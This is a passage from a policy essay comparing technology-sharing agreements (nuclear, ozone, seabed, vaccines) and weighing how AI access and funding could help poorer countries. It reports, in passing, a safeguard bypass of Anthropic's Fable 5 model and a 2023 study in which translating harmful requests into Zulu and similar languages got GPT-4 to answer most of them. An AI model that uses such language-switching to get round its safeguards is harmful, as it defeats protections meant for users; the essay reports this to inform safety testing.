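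Researchers disagree about whether sharing civilian nuclear technology made proliferation more likely. *Spreading Temptation* (Matthew Fuhrmann, 2009) found that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, 2014) found a similar pattern for IAEA assistance related to nuclear fuel. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Nicholas Miller, 2017) argues that a civilian programme makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and gives a country more to lose from sanctions. Both effects could be real. The statistics are hard to interpret because a country that wants a bomb may seek civilian help for that reason.

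AI fits the nuclear model poorly in two ways. Inspectors can count fuel rods to check that none are missing, but counting doesn't reveal that a model has been copied, because the original stays in place. And a reactor that produces electricity isn't itself a weapon, while people can use the same general-purpose model to help a nurse or to attack a hospital.

### The ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs then used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of these chemicals per person a year got ten extra years to comply.

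That allowance gave the largest of them considerable leverage. India and China together had about 1.85 billion people in the late 1980s. At 0.3 kg per person, they could have used 555,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of what the world consumed in 1986. Neither joined at first, and both wanted rich countries to pay for the change.

In London in 1990, governments agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs". If a refrigerator factory needs $3 million to stop using CFCs but would have spent $1 million on new machinery anyway, the fund can pay the other $2 million. The initial budget for 1991–93 was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

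Rich countries contribute according to the UN's scale of dues. They have provided more than $4 billion since 1991 and agreed a budget of $965 million for 2024–26. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on the committee that spends the money. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so neither group can approve a project alone.

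The London amendments also cover cases where donors don't deliver what they promised. The protocol states that developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" the promised finance and technology. A country that can't meet its obligations because this help hasn't arrived may notify the secretariat, and the other members can't start proceedings against it until they have met to consider the case. Most designs for an AI exchange lack this kind of protection.

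Members of the protocol stopped buying the controlled chemicals from countries outside it in 1990 and later stopped selling to them. Countries that stayed out therefore lost access to both members' supplies and the fund.

Technology was harder to obtain than money. The protocol asks members to take "every practicable step" to transfer substitutes on fair and most favourable terms, but companies owned the patents. In a study of India's experience, Jayashree Watal, a former Indian trade negotiator, reported that the owner of one leading substitute asked an Indian firm for $25 million or a majority stake in a joint venture. Money helped because recipients could often buy from another company or choose another substitute.

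Every UN member state has joined the Montreal Protocol, and members have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 state over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. Members have repeatedly tightened the limits, and they can vote to speed up the schedule for a chemical already on the list without a new round of ratification. A ceiling on training runs would need a similar procedure.

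But the protocol had advantages that an AI agreement would lack. A small number of chemical companies made most CFCs, and some expected to profit from the substitutes. Scientists could also check compliance from outside a country by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported unexplained emissions of one banned CFC, and colleagues later traced much of the increase to eastern China, after which emissions fell. A secret training run would leave no comparable trace in the atmosphere. Countries also gained no military power by continuing to use CFCs, as they might by continuing frontier AI research.

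Incremental cost would also be hard to define for AI. The fund could calculate the cost of converting a factory because the factory still made equivalent refrigerators afterwards. A similar fund for AI could calculate the cost of inspectors' salaries or a chip register, but it could not easily put a price on a more capable model that a country agreed never to build.

### Compulsory transfer and the seabed

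The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea contained a much stronger promise of technology. It declared the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind, limited production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land, and created an International Seabed Authority to license mining. The Authority would have its own mining company, the Enterprise, and members would finance its first mine with interest-free loans and loan guarantees.

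A private company seeking a licence had to promise its mining technology to the Enterprise, on fair commercial terms, if the Enterprise couldn't get something equivalent on the open market. The company had to make the same promise to developing countries that wanted to mine areas reserved for them. These duties would last until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

The United States refused to sign, and Britain and West Germany also stayed out. Almost all of the first 60 states to ratify were developing countries, which had neither the mining technology nor the money for the Enterprise. They had secured the terms they wanted in the text but faced the prospect of running the system alone.

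Negotiators rewrote the seabed rules in July 1994, four months before the convention took effect. They ended compulsory technology transfer, leaving the Enterprise and developing countries to seek technology on the open market or through joint ventures. They also dropped the production limits and the duty to finance the Enterprise. New rules for the Authority's council let groups of consumers, investors, exporters and developing countries each block decisions, and reserved a seat for the world's largest economy.

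Most industrial countries then joined. The United States still hasn't, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining in international waters, outside the Authority.

A broader attempt at technology rules failed at about the same time. From 1978 to 1985, governments held six sessions of a UN conference on a code of conduct for technology transfer, but they never adopted one. Developing countries wanted binding rules against restrictive licence terms, while industrial countries wanted voluntary guidelines and ordinary contract law.

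The seabed rules are only a rough guide to AI, because nobody was mining the seabed commercially when governments wrote them. Metal prices had also fallen, so developing countries gave up a claim to profits that did not yet exist. AI companies already have large revenues, which makes a promise to share their technology worth more and gives them a stronger reason to resist it.

### Vaccines and a bargain still under negotiation

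COVAX, the scheme launched in 2020 to share covid vaccines, did not ask poorer countries for any restraint. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, ran it with the World Health Organization (WHO) and a research fund. Donors pledged more than $10 billion, and 92 poorer economies could get doses through its subsidised arm. Gavi's board gives donor governments and recipient governments five seats each.

COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but reached its first billion only in January 2022. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Rich countries had signed their own contracts with manufacturers earlier. COVAX also depended heavily on one producer, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged there in March 2021, the Indian government halted most vaccine exports, and deliveries to COVAX didn't resume until November. Recipients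 had seats on the board, but these did not help them obtain doses that were in India.

COVAX had shipped nearly two billion vaccine doses by the time it closed at the end of 2023. These saved many lives, but would have saved more if they had come a year earlier.

A separate effort tried to pass on the ability to make vaccines. In 2021, WHO and its partners set up a hub for mRNA vaccines at Afrigen, a company in Cape Town. Moderna, an American manufacturer, had said it wouldn't enforce its covid patents during the pandemic but didn't share its methods. By early 2022, Afrigen's scientists had used published information to make their own version in the laboratory, and they began training manufacturers in other countries. But demand for covid vaccines collapsed before the hub had one ready to sell.

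AstraZeneca's voluntary transfer to the Serum Institute worked much faster. The Indian company already had large factories, received the process from the developer, and made more than a billion doses in 2021. Afrigen had to rediscover the process and find partners to build up production. The two vaccines used different technologies, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but it suggests that a developer's help and existing capacity make a large difference.

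Governments wrote some of these lessons into the WHO Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025. Technology transfer was the last point in dispute, according to *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025). Countries with large drug industries opposed any compulsory transfer, and Dawn reported that the words "mutually agreed" appeared to settle the matter. Under that wording, a manufacturer can decline to share its process.

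In the agreement's central exchange, a country that detects a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data, and would get a fair chance at the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. The Peninsula reports that participating manufacturers would supply WHO with 20% of their production during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. Companies can choose whether to join.

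The Pandemic Agreement leaves its working rules to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and no country can sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly adopts the annex (CIDRAP, *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*). Negotiators missed the first deadline for the annex, in May 2026, and the Assembly gave them another year.

The main obstacle is disagreement over when a drug company becomes bound to share. Developing countries want it to sign a contract before it receives a sample or sequence. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79*, blame the delay partly on developed countries' reluctance to accept this condition. They write for the Third World Network, which campaigns for the developing countries' position, but they quote the delegates at length. The African Group argued that a contract signed after the company has a patented product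 comes too late. Pakistan objected to a "hybrid" system with one open and one controlled route to the data, because a company could use the open route and owe nothing. Namibia warned that if sharing viruses is a duty and sharing vaccines is an option, "we will have written inequity into international law with our own hands".

Developing countries have kept to this demand. Nearly every regional group that spoke at the September round called for binding contracts, according to *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026). *WHO* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that the round ended without consensus and that governments were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential. After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador saw considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen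 über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Member states now hope to finish the annex for the Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

Even then, 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The exchange will therefore start well over five years after negotiations began in 2022, if it starts at all. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, took no part in the final talks on the main text.

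Developing countries can hold out in these talks because drug companies need their samples. An AI company doesn't need anything so specific from Malawi.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The first large test of whether access to frontier AI is dependable took place without a treaty. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later, the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department.

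The order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Officials acted after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. An official told Axios that the government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official also said the model had to stay locked until government computer systems were better protected. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the letter required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer, with financial and civil penalties for violations.

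Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes the danger. The company found that several less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working attack. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but government testers agreed that its safeguards were very strong. If Anthropic was right, foreigners lost a useful model, and attackers could still use other models to do what had alarmed the US government.

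The legal basis was weak. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell one company in confidence, without prior public notice, that a transaction now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal authorities in the letter. One is a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order also covered nurses in Kenya and engineers in Canada. The other lets agencies set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

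Both leave open whether using a hosted model is an export at all, since the weights stay on the company's servers. Under export rules, a "release" to a foreigner has usually meant handing over something like source code, and Commerce had treated cloud computing as a service the rules don't cover. Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on millions of the hosted model's answers, a practice called distillation. The law review's essay doubts that this is enough. A company sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Unless a court or Congress settles the question, officials could send a similar letter about another model.

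The executive order that Tanner and colleagues describe, signed ten days earlier, gave no protection because it ruled out mandatory licensing only under its own voluntary process, and Commerce used a different law.

The government restored access to Americans first. On 26 June it let listed "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number of organisations at about 100. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. At the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the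 time but also caused more refusals of harmless requests, and had promised the government earlier access to future models.

The direct damage abroad was probably modest. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a British member of parliament said hospitals had suddenly lost Fable 5. But the model had been public for only three days, which is hardly enough time for a hospital to rebuild its systems around it. Most users could return to an older Anthropic model or switch to a competitor. Suspending every American model, or one that clinics had used for two years, would have done far more harm.

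The political effect was larger. Fortune (2026) reports that European businesses were unsettled to discover that a foreign government could cut them off without warning or appeal. In India, the suspension prompted proposals for a national AI fund of ₹500 billion a year, about $5 billion, and calls to use open and Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. Another Fortune article (2026) notes that Chinese open-weight models were already popular in many developing countries because of their price.

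Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that the government undermined its own programme for exporting American AI. Kerry was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance appeared in 2013, and recalls that foreign distrust outlasted the reforms that followed. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the strategy behind the export programme was "no longer relevant" to the people making decisions.

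The US Commerce Department treated allies no better than other countries. It cut off Britain, Japan and India, which had joined Pax Silica in February, even though the group had promised to try to give trusted partners access. At the G7 summit a few days later, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed privileged access for trusted partners, according to CEPA. After the cutoff, allies had reason to ask for a contract instead of relying on another promise.

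### Which lessons carry over to AI

| Agreement | Limits accepted | Promise to poorer countries | Who pays | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | No nuclear weapons; inspections | "Fullest possible exchange" of civilian technology | Mostly voluntary fund, about €90 million a year | IAEA board; five nuclear powers can veto amendments | Few new nuclear states; exports later tightened |
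| Montreal Protocol | Phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals | Ten extra years, extra costs, access to substitutes | Rich countries, by UN scale; $965 million for 2024–26 | Equal votes for donors and recipients | About 99% phase-out |
| Law of the Sea, 1982 seabed rules | Licences and production limits | Compulsory sale of mining technology | Companies' fees; members' loans to the Enterprise | Seabed Authority | Governments dropped the promise in 1994 |
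| COVAX | None | Two billion doses by the end of 2021 | Donors, more than $10 billion; richer members paid their own way | Gavi's board | About half on time |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Duty to share pathogens and data | 20% of participating makers' output | Manufacturers, through donations and lower prices | Member states | Not yet open for signature |

The ozone agreement is the only clear success in the table, so the table can't show which of its features mattered most, but the other cases offer evidence that some of them did matter. Donors to the ozone fund owed amounts that anyone could check. Where a text left the amount or the terms to the giver, as with "fullest possible" and "mutually agreed", the giver could do little and still claim to have complied. An AI agreement could avoid this by promising a fixed quantity of computing time or a guaranteed period of service.

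The ozone agreement also made membership worthwhile, because the fund paid only members, and members restricted trade with everyone else. The nuclear suppliers' exemption for India made membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty less worthwhile, because it opened nuclear trade to a country that had not joined. Open-weight models would make it harder to limit the benefits of an AI agreement to its members.

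Earlier agreements offer little evidence that forcing unwilling companies to transfer technology works. The governments of mining companies stayed out of the seabed regime until the duty to transfer technology was removed, and Afrigen had to work without Moderna's help. Paying the owner worked better for ozone substitutes and for AstraZeneca's vaccine. For AI, this suggests a fund that buys licences and hosting from developers, with recipients holding half the votes on how to spend it.

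A vote over how money is spent can't guarantee supply, as India's halt to vaccine exports showed. A government facing what it regards as an emergency may override a company's contracts and its own promises. At Tarapur, France was ready to replace the United States as fuel supplier, so the plant kept running. COVAX had no comparable replacement for the Serum Institute and was set back eight months. In June 2026, customers who lost access to Fable 5 had plenty of other models to choose from.

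A joint limit on frontier research could remove that protection, because the United States and China are the two countries most able to replace each other as suppliers. If they agreed to jointly withhold technology from countries that broke the rules, a country they wrongly accused would have no other supplier. A safeguard like the ozone agreement's, which protects members whose promised help hasn't arrived, would then mainly help countries whose cooperation the developer countries need. The United Arab Emirates, for example, could suspend inspections of its data centres until its access was restored. Malawi would have no large data centres to close to inspectors, so its access would have to depend on something the suppliers couldn't switch off, such as model weights already stored in the region.

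## Whether transfer would spread the gains from automation, and what it would cost

A supplier can't take back a model stored in Nairobi or Delhi, but having a copy doesn't by itself make anyone richer. Economists disagree about whether AI will help poor countries catch up or leave them further behind. Much depends on whether it mainly replaces workers, whom poor countries have in abundance, or mainly supplies expertise, which they lack.

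### How automation could leave poor countries behind

Automation can shift income from workers to the people who own the machines and software. Suppose a factory adds $10 million of value a year, of which $6 million goes to wages and $4 million to the owners. New machines raise the total to $12 million but cut wages to $3 million, leaving $9 million for the owners. If the owners live in the country, its government could tax them enough to make everyone better off. If they live abroad, GDP rises by $2 million while residents' income from the factory falls by half. Growth figures could then make the transfer look like a success even though local people lost income.

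Automation can also draw investment towards rich countries. A machine that does one worker's job for $10,000 a year saves $30,000 where the wage is $40,000, and saves nothing where the wage is $3,000. Savers looking for the best return, including those who live in the poor country, will put their money into the rich one.

Many poor countries also rely on cheap labour to compete for export business. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, from the UN's trade and development body, warns that AI could undermine this advantage. The Philippine outsourcing industry, which answers calls and handles paperwork for foreign companies, employed about 1.8 million people and earned about $38 billion in 2024. If a bank in Ohio can rent an AI agent for less than a Manila salary, Philippine firms can no longer win its contract by offering cheap labour. The Philippines would then have fewer dollars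 to pay for imported fuel, medicine and AI subscriptions.

### What the growth models assume and find

Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz (2021), in *Technological Progress, Artificial Intelligence, and Inclusive Growth*, set out the theory behind these fears. They argue that if AI mostly saves labour and its markets give most of the profit to whoever is ahead, poverty and inequality could rise around the world while highly skilled people and the leading countries gain. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, add that AI may reduce the need for natural resources, which would hurt the countries that export them. They fear that AI could reverse the gains developing countries have made over half a century by joining the world economy.

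A whole country can lose in this way if the price of its exports falls far enough. Its government can't fully compensate the losers by taxing the winners, because most of the winners are abroad. That strengthens the case for changing global rules as well as domestic policy, and Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz propose both. Their assumptions may not hold everywhere. Building data centres, for example, has so far increased demand for copper, which Chile and the Democratic Republic of Congo export.

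At the IMF, Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, modelled AI as an improvement in "robots", a kind of capital that can closely replace workers. The rich and the poor country in the model differ only in their general level of productivity. A simplified version looks like this:

Y = A × Kᵅ × (L + bR)¹⁻ᵅ

Y is output, A is general productivity, K is ordinary capital such as buildings, L is the number of workers, R is the number of robots, and b is how much work each robot does. The exponent α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital, often about a third.

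Suppose both countries have 100 workers. The rich one has 50 robots because its wages are high, and the poor one has 5. If b doubles from 1 to 2 in both countries, the rich country's effective workforce grows from 150 to 200, and its output rises by 21%. The poor country's grows from 105 to 110, and its output rises by 3%.

The gap can widen further when capital moves between countries. Alonso and colleagues find that capital flows from the poor country to the rich one, so the poor country's GDP falls for a time. In a version of their model where robots replace only unskilled workers, a country with many such workers may suffer a permanent fall in GDP because its exports lose value.

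This model fits factory robots better than software. A robot costs about as much in Malawi as in Germany, but a developer can charge Malawian customers much less for a chatbot and still cover the cost of running it. If AI assistants cost a few dollars a month, they could be worth paying for even where wages are low, so poor countries needn't start with so few "robots".

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, come closer to testing whether transfer would help. In their IMF model, countries differ in how much of their economy AI affects, how well prepared they are, and how easily they can get data and technology. They estimate that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income ones. Better preparation and access would narrow this gap but not close it, so transfer is worthwhile in this model.

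The most recent of these models, in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026), represents workers and retirees in a small economy that trades and borrows abroad. Advanced economies adopt AI sooner and immediately grow faster. Poorer ones adopt it later and can catch up, so the divergence is temporary, though it could last a long time.

Even a temporary delay is expensive. Suppose AI adds one percentage point a year to growth for ten years, and a poor country starts ten years after a rich one. After two decades, both have had the same boost, but the poor country has lost income equal to about one year of its original GDP, compared with starting at the same time as the rich one. This is a good argument for early transfer, even if poor countries would eventually catch up.

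### Cheap expertise where experts are scarce

People who expect poor countries to gain most think of AI as a substitute for experts those countries don't have. Malawi has fewer than one doctor for every 10,000 people, while Germany has about 45. A tool that gives fairly good medical advice could help more in a Malawian village, where people might otherwise get no advice at all, than in Munich, where patients can see specialists.

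*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Nigeria that supports this view. For six weeks, secondary pupils practised English after school with Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, while teachers in the room guided them. Pupils who won places by lottery scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those who didn't, a large effect for such a short programme. Pupils at every level improved, but those who already did well gained most, so the programme didn't close the gaps between pupils.

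Office work shows the opposite pattern. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their company introduced an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies based partly on how the best agents handled similar problems. Agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Inexperienced agents improved most, while the best ones gained little. If this held across an economy, countries short of experienced staff would benefit most.

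But we can't infer what happens to pay or jobs from a 15% rise in output per worker. The company could serve more customers, or serve the same number with 13% fewer agents. Newer models can also handle many conversations without a human agent, and a ceiling on frontier research wouldn't change that, because the models already exist.

Jobs matter especially because so many young people will need them. The World Bank's *Jobs, Small AI, and Private Capital* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion are expected to reach working age in developing countries over the next 10 to 15 years, while at current rates those economies would create only about 400 million jobs. The bank promotes "small AI", meaning cheap tools that do a particular task on ordinary devices. Such tools seem less likely to destroy jobs than an agent that replaces a call centre, because they can help people do their existing work, as a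 better weather forecast helps a farmer.

In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, the IMF's Imam and Temple (2026) help explain when each side is likely to be right. They find that economies below a threshold of human capital, roughly the skills and education of the workforce, have particular trouble moving up. If AI mostly helps skilled workers and capable firms, it will widen the gap. If it makes learning and adopting technology cheaper, it could help countries below the threshold to cross it. Imam and Temple want governments to track which is happening, and to design AI programmes that are easy to learn and install as well as cheap to obtain.

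### Who uses AI now

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North and 14.1% in the Global South used generative AI in the second half of 2025, up from 22.9% and 13.1% in the first half. The gap grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points, but use grew at nearly the same proportional rate in both regions, so people in the North remained about 1.75 times as likely to use AI.

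Countries within these averages differ widely. In the United Arab Emirates 64% of working-age people used AI, and in Singapore 61%, compared with 28% in the United States. A country evidently doesn't need to build frontier models to use them widely, although both leading countries are rich.

Anthropic publishes a different measure, which divides each country's share of the use of its Claude models by that country's share of the working-age population. In the September 2025 report, the ratio was 4.6 for Singapore, 3.6 for the United States, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. These figures probably exaggerate the divide, because they leave out people who use free Chinese models. They are also more than a year old and may be out of date.

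The number of users doesn't measure how much they gain. A student who asks a chatbot for a joke counts the same as a clinic that uses one for every patient. Governments differ even more in their readiness to use AI well. The UN Innovation Network's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that in Asia and the Pacific, readiness exceeds 70% in advanced economies and is below 20% in fragile states.

### The UN panel's brief on capacity

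In November 2026 the UN's scientific panel published a brief on what countries need in order to benefit from AI. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that a country can use existing systems, adapt an openly available model, or build its own. The panel thinks the choice should depend on the problem, the resources available and national priorities. It also notes that the effect of frontier models on the productivity of whole economies is still uncertain.

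These findings support the limits-first argument that most poor countries would lose little at first from a halt at the frontier. The panel doesn't recommend a halt, but it wants effective safeguards on frontier models before and after companies deploy them.

The strongest evidence of benefit is for tools that do one job. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that such tools have brought documented gains in health and agriculture. Poor countries are short of doctors and farm advisers, so even modest tools can help in these sectors.

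Language is a serious obstacle because models perform much worse in many less-used languages, and in some of them users can get around the safeguards more easily. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 79% of the requests when the attacker could try several languages, compared with less than 1% in English. Developers have improved their models since then, but the panel still found the problem in 2026.

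A health ministry can therefore receive a model that passed every safety test in English but is unsafe in Tigrinya. The panel recommends writing test questions with native speakers, so that governments can find such failures themselves. It also thinks data has the highest reuse value of any investment, although data currently gets the least money. Once a ministry has a good set of Tigrinya medical questions, it can test every new model with them, whereas a chip bought in the same year would soon be out of date.

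### Two Kenyan experiments

Absorptive capacity is the ability to turn access to technology into production and income. It is easiest to see when similar technology succeeds in one place and fails in another. Two studies in Kenya, both using OpenAI's models, come close to that comparison.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Some clinicians had an AI tool that checked their notes and warned them about possible mistakes. In a sample of records reviewed by independent doctors, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The fall in errors is impressive, though OpenAI helped to run the study and the difference in how many patients recovered was small enough to be due to chance.

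The tool achieved this only with a lot of support. At first, clinicians often left its most serious warnings unresolved. Penda then had colleagues coach them, tracked how they responded, and rewarded good use. Among clinicians who had the tool, the share of visits that ended with a serious warning unresolved fell from over a third to about a fifth. Penda already had electronic records, reliable connections and managers who could change how people worked. A ministry that installed the same software in clinics with paper records would get much less from it.

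Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya, giving some an AI adviser on WhatsApp and the rest a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference to sales and profits. Owners whose businesses had been doing well did about 15% better with it, but those whose businesses had been struggling did about 8% worse.

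Both groups asked the same model for help. The most likely explanation is that the stronger owners were better at judging which advice suited their business. "Advertise more" suits a shop with loyal customers and spare stock, but not one that can't pay its rent. Nobody coached these owners as Penda coached its clinicians. The comparison is imperfect because running a shop and treating patients are very different jobs, but it suggests that a transfer programme should pay for supervision and training as well as software.

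Many governments lack the basic organisation for this. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) reports that 59% of UN member states and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024. When the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that AI's benefits "land where institutions, skills and data already exist".

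### What the proposed Global Fund would pay for

The UN's financing plan, which António Guterres submitted in July 2025, sorts countries into five tiers. In the lowest, internet connections and electricity are unreliable, there is little usable data, and private investors see almost no return. The plan would give these countries a minimum level of skills, compute, data and models, along with a national strategy. Under the plan, they would combine a little local computing with rented cloud services.

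A Global Fund for AI would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and help a group of countries reach the next tier in two to four years. Donors, UN bodies and representatives of recipients would sit on its steering committee, and independent experts would assess proposals. In February 2026, Guterres set the target at $3 billion, which he described as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026).

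If the fund divided $3 billion equally among the 92 countries that the UN counts as vulnerable, each would get about $33 million, or $8 million a year for four years. That could pay for 16 H100 chips, several dozen engineers, a language dataset and some training, but not a power station. A separate World Bank and African Development Bank programme aims to connect 300 million Africans to electricity by 2030, which would cost around $90 billion.

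The fund has made slow progress. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports that Guterres promised in July to present recommendations for the fund soon, and that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a related training network. allAfrica still described the fund as a proposal on 23 November. The UN has not published a total for money pledged to the fund.

The record of an existing UN fund suggests that the Global Fund's $3 billion target could be hard to reach. The Digital Cooperation Fund, which supports AI governance and other digital projects, started in 2023. Its *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) reports that donors had committed $8.6 million by March 2026, which is about 0.3% of the Global Fund's target.

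Other donors have offered more. The Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion in September 2026 to widen access to AI, according to AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026). Whitehead (2026), in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*, reports that the African Development Bank and the UN's development agency are starting a joint programme in five countries. But governments and banks often announce funding before they have secured it. The United Nations cites as an example a $60 billion AI fund for Africa agreed at a summit in early 2025, and notes that several such announcements named no clear source of funding.

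The plan suggests a few ways to raise money beyond ordinary donations. One is for large technology platforms to give 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of their transactions. On $5 trillion of sales and payments, that would raise between $500 million and $2.5 billion a year. But the contribution would be voluntary, so a platform could save money by letting its competitors pay. Unitaid, a health agency, has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 from a charge on airline tickets. At that rate, about $130 million a year, it would take 23 years to reach the AI fund's target.

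Bonds could provide money sooner. Gavi's donors signed binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and investors lent against them. Gavi's funding nearly doubled in the scheme's first five years. The UN suggests using AI bonds for data centres, among other things. Using them to buy chips seems unwise, since donors would still be paying for the hardware long after it was obsolete. Bonds make more sense for power lines, fibre-optic cables and university departments.

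Creditors could also cancel part of a country's debt if its government spent the same amount on AI skills or infrastructure. This could help a country with large repayments, but it would leave less money for schools and clinics than cancelling the debt without conditions.

### Profit pledges, levies and shares

The Global Fund depends on donors' generosity each time it needs money. Dennis and colleagues list other ways of sharing the proceeds of AI, including taxes on profits, equity in AI companies and direct cash transfers. These could raise far more if AI became very profitable.

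In *The Windfall Clause*, the best-known proposal for a voluntary promise, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) suggested that AI companies sign a contract now to give away part of any extraordinary profits later. A company might sign because the chance of paying seems remote and the promise improves its reputation. In one illustrative version, it would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

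With world output at $120 trillion, a company would start paying once its profit passed $120 billion. A company that made $1 trillion would owe 1% of the $880 billion above that threshold, or $8.8 billion. If ten companies made $100 billion each, the total profit would be the same, but none of them would owe anything. The clause would therefore raise little from an industry whose large profits are divided among many companies. No leading developer appears to have signed such a clause.

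A levy on AI profits would be compulsory and would apply from the first dollar. If the industry made $1 trillion a year in profit, a 1% levy would raise $10 billion. The World Bank raised its poverty line to $3 a day in June 2025 and now counts about 808 million people below it. Shared equally among them, the levy would give each person $12.38 a year, or just over 3 cents a day.

A payment of $12 wouldn't lift many people out of poverty. Giving each person $100 a year would require a levy of about 8%. If poor people were on average 50 cents a day short of what they needed, closing the gap would cost about $147 billion a year, or nearly 15% of the assumed profits. That rate is high but not absurd by the standards of company taxes.

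The $10 billion would achieve more if governments spent it on capacity. It is more than three times Guterres's target and would come every year. By comparison, rich countries gave about $212 billion in aid of all kinds in 2024.

The assumed trillion is the weakest part of the example. OpenAI and Anthropic spent more than they earned through 2025, while NVIDIA, which sells the chips, made a profit of about $120 billion in the year to January 2026. A levy only on companies that train models might have raised nothing. Including chip and cloud companies would raise much more, but officials would then have to decide how much of Amazon's or Google's profit came from AI, and each company would have a good reason to attribute its profits to something else.

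A joint limit on frontier research could raise or lower these profits. Existing developers would save the enormous cost of training new models and face fewer new competitors, so their profits might rise. Profits would fall if the limit prevented companies from building the most valuable systems, or if open-weight models caught up with the last closed ones. A country that accepted a limit in return for a percentage of profits would therefore be taking a considerable risk, and a fixed annual payment would be safer.

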